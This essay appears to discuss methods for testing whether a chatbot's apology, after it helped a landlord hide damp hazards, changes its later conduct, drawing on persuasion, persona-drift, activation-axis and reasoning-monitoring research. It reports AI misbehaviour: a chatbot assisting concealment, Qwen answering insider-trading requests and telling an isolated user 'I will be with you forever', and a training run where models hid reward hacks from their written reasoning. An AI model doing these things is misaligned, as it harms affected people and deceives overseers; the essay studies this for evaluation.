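Geng and colleagues tried five persuasion techniques, including giving information and appealing to empathy, and found that the choice of technique affected what models said more than what they did. Depending on the technique, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 61% to 73% of cases and its actions in 40% to 44%. In a statistical test on GPT-5 and Claude, technique had a clear effect on statements and none on actions. This evidence comes from only two models, but if the pattern is general, a moving story could change a chatbot's stated values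 more than its conduct.

In the persuasion conversations, stated positions shifted early and then levelled off, but actions kept shifting over the ten rounds. An evaluator who tests the letting form straight after message 40 could miss a later change, so some copies should include another ten or twenty ordinary messages before the test. The same delayed change may not appear here, however, because the persuading model kept arguing throughout, while the landlord would have gone back to asking about parking.

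Geng and colleagues also tested which part of a text changed a model's position. For each political question, they blacked out up to 200 of the most closely related sentences. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90% of cases after reading complete conservative books, and in 83% to 90% after reading the censored versions. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. But when Grok 4 read only the relevant sentences, its position changed in 77% to 90% of cases, so either part of the text alone had nearly the same effect as the whole. The figures come from only three books and ten questions.

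All these measurements came immediately after the debate or the reading. Geng and colleagues did not test how long the changes lasted.

### After a summary

When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, software may replace the older messages with a summary. In the landlord's chat, the summary might record that she lets a damp ground-floor flat, that the tenant's child went into hospital, and that the assistant apologised and promised not to help conceal hazards. The chatbot would then treat that promise as an instruction even if nothing else of the turnaround survived. The evaluator should therefore test the chatbot with one summary that includes the promise and another that gives only the facts. If the chatbot refuses the second listing only when the summary includes the promise, it is following the recorded promise.

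A summary might strip out the mood of a conversation and bring back the default persona. *ContextEcho* tested something similar in 57 real coding sessions. Models answered questions about themselves, such as what their favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model typically replies that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it may name Python. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the default assistant. The drift score was the difference between that score and the same model's score after meaningless filler of equal length. With one long session as context, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

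The software summarised the context 169 times across the sessions. On average, drift changed by −0.03 from before a summary to after it, so summarising did not reliably reset the persona. But there was little drift to remove. Claude Sonnet 5, the model used in this part of the study, drifted by only 0.165 points on average, and judges from different model families disagreed on whether it had drifted at all. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 points, about half the average drift, as equivalent to none. Their result is therefore good evidence against a complete reset but weaker evidence against a partial one.

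The result also concerns the model's manner. Naming a favourite language doesn't mean a model has become less honest, and the drift didn't depend on what happened in a particular session, since shuffled text from the same session and text from an unrelated one had similar effects. The landlord's summary could keep the chatbot's warm, confiding tone and lose its reasons for refusing, or the reverse, so the evaluator should score tone and reasons separately.

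A short exchange was much more effective than a summary. The researchers inserted about 78 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) reminding the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and showing it a terse answer. This restored the assistant's usual manner on nearly every model. After that reminder, it is unsurprising that a model denies having a favourite language. But on new tests of output format, an equally long exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well. The chatbot's vow may influence its later replies in the same way, because it is a recent, explicit statement of how the assistant behaves.

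### The Assistant Axis

With access to the model's weights, the evaluator could also record its activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to measure how close a model is to its default persona.

They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, using five descriptions of each role and the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and they discarded the failures. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role, and they made another for the model answering as its normal self. The axis is the difference between the default vector and the average of the $R$ roles that the model had fully adopted:

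$$v = \bar a_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar a_r .$$

If $h$ is the average activation during a reply, its projection onto the axis is

$$s = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is higher the more the reply resembles the default Assistant in this respect.

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users in each of four areas. The models stayed near the Assistant end when coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one case, Qwen 3 32B told a user who was isolating themselves from other people, "I will be with you forever."

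The landlord's chat starts with practical questions and ends with a distressed user. Her news could push the model away from the Assistant end just as its words start to sound more ethical. The return-to-default explanation predicts movement toward that end, so the projection could help distinguish a return to default from a performance of remorse.

The evaluator should put the same question, such as how to word the deposit clause, to the before-news copies and the apology copies. Comparing messages 38 and 40 directly would be misleading, because any difference could just reflect the difference between a routine question and bad news. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. A higher projection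 in the apology copies would suggest a return towards the default persona, and a lower one would suggest that the penitent is another role. But practical questions tend to bring a model back to the Assistant end anyway, which could hide a real difference, so the evaluator should try several kinds of question.

In one conversation in the study, Qwen returned to its default without a redemption plot, as nobody had accused it of anything and there was no victim. A user instructed it to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and it answered a series of unethical requests while its projection was far outside the Assistant range. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research, and the projection gradually rose back into that range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

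### Why the projection may not settle it

A reply's distance from the Assistant doesn't show whether the character is good. In Lu and colleagues' tests, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, though the demon gave more harmful answers. An accomplice and a repentant sinner might also be equally far away. The correlation between a model's position and its rate of harmful replies on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

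The accomplice might also resemble the Assistant. The roles nearest the Assistant end include consultants and reviewers, and a cheerful adviser who suggests photographing a room from the doorway sounds much like a consultant. The projection could therefore stay high through 38 messages of concealment. If the Assistant is a character, as Marks and colleagues argue, a high projection shows which character is present, but not whether its promises will affect later conduct.

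An intervention would be more informative than a measurement. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant end. With $v$ scaled to length one and a minimum projection of $\tau$, they replace each activation $h$ with

$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, this adds 2 units of $v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 6, nothing changes. Capping several layers of the model cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get round safety training) by nearly 60% without reducing scores on general benchmarks. The evaluator could regenerate message 40 with capping. If the confession disappears and the chatbot advises the landlord to tell the doctor about the damp, the confession probably depended on leaving the default persona. If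 the confession appears just as often, that would suggest the default Assistant would make it too.

The method has been shown to work only on the three open models that Lu and colleagues used, none of which was a frontier model or ran in a reasoning mode. They also note that a straight line may be too simple to represent a persona. In *ContextEcho*, adjusting activations along one axis did not restore the assistant's scores. If the landlord's chatbot is a commercial product, only its developer could try capping.

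*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that trains two models together, one to describe an activation in words and one to rebuild the activation from that description. If the description of an activation from message 40 mentioned the climax of a story, that would be some evidence that the model was following a story arc. But a description can be good enough to rebuild most of an activation and still be wrong about the detail the evaluator cares about.

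Anthropic's interpretability team is cautious about such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult. Translating activations into text was going better, and Anthropic was already using such tools for monitoring, but they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An evaluator whose tools are no better than Anthropic's shouldn't let an internal measurement outweigh a dishonest letting form.

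### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. If a model wrote in its reasoning before message 40 that the scene called for a confession, that would be strong evidence of story completion. Moral reflection there would be much weaker evidence of a response to reasons, because the model writes the reasoning and the reply from the same context, and a model playing a repentant character would write repentant reasoning too.

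Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its conduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, words related to reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention increased from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks grew in line with the signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

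The tasks did not involve morality, but a chatbot whose developer penalised self-serving or manipulative reasoning might likewise learn to write better reasons without acting any better. The evaluator usually won't know what the developer penalised.

Newer models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So if the reasoning before message 40 doesn't mention a story, that is poor evidence that the story had no influence.

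### Redemption stories and sobriety

Research on people suggests it would be a mistake to dismiss the apology in message 40 just because it is so conventional. In *Sobering Stories* (2013), the psychologists William Dunlop and Jessica Tracy asked recovering alcoholics to describe their last drink, and coded whether each account contained self-redemption, meaning a positive change in the narrator's personality after a bad experience. People sober for more than four years told such stories more often than people sober for six months or less.

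That comparison can't show whether the story or the sobriety came first, since people who have been sober for years have had time to find a better story. Dunlop and Tracy therefore followed newly sober participants over the next few months. Of those who had told a redemptive story at the start, 83% stayed sober between the two assessments, compared with 44% of the others. Differences in personality, severity of dependence, involvement in a recovery programme, initial health and initial length of sobriety did not explain the gap.

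The story of the drinker who hits bottom and becomes a new person is very conventional, and members of recovery groups hear it constantly, but the people who told it were more likely to stay sober. If equal numbers had told redemptive and non-redemptive stories, those who stayed sober would have been about 2.8 times as likely to have told a redemptive one as those who relapsed. A stock plot can therefore accompany real change, and the familiar plot of message 40 is not by itself evidence that the chatbot's conduct will stay the same.

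The study doesn't show that the stories caused the sobriety. Someone with a stronger motive to stop drinking, or a more supportive family, might both tell a more hopeful story and drink less. The benefits of redemptive stories also vary between groups. McCoy and Dunlop (2017) found that adult children of alcoholics who told more redemptive stories had poorer emotional functioning.

The comparison with a chatbot fails more basically because a recovering alcoholic carries the story into the next day, with the same memory and body, while a chatbot's story ends with the chat, apart from any saved note. Dunlop and Tracy's result also depends on some people being more likely than others to stay sober. Every copy of the landlord's model has the same weights, so a copy that writes a redemption story doesn't have a firmer character than one that writes about dehumidifiers.

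Within a single chat, though, the evaluator can run a better-controlled version of their study. The evaluator generates 200 replies starting from message 39, has coders mark which ones tell a redemption story, and continues every copy with the same letting form. The copies are identical up to the reply, so a hidden motive can't explain a later difference, as it could with people. Some replies will include practical advice as well as remorse, so the evaluator should compare only replies with similar advice. If the chatbot then declares the mould more often after telling a redemption story, the story has improved its conduct for the rest of that chat, even if the chatbot told it only because it fit the plot.
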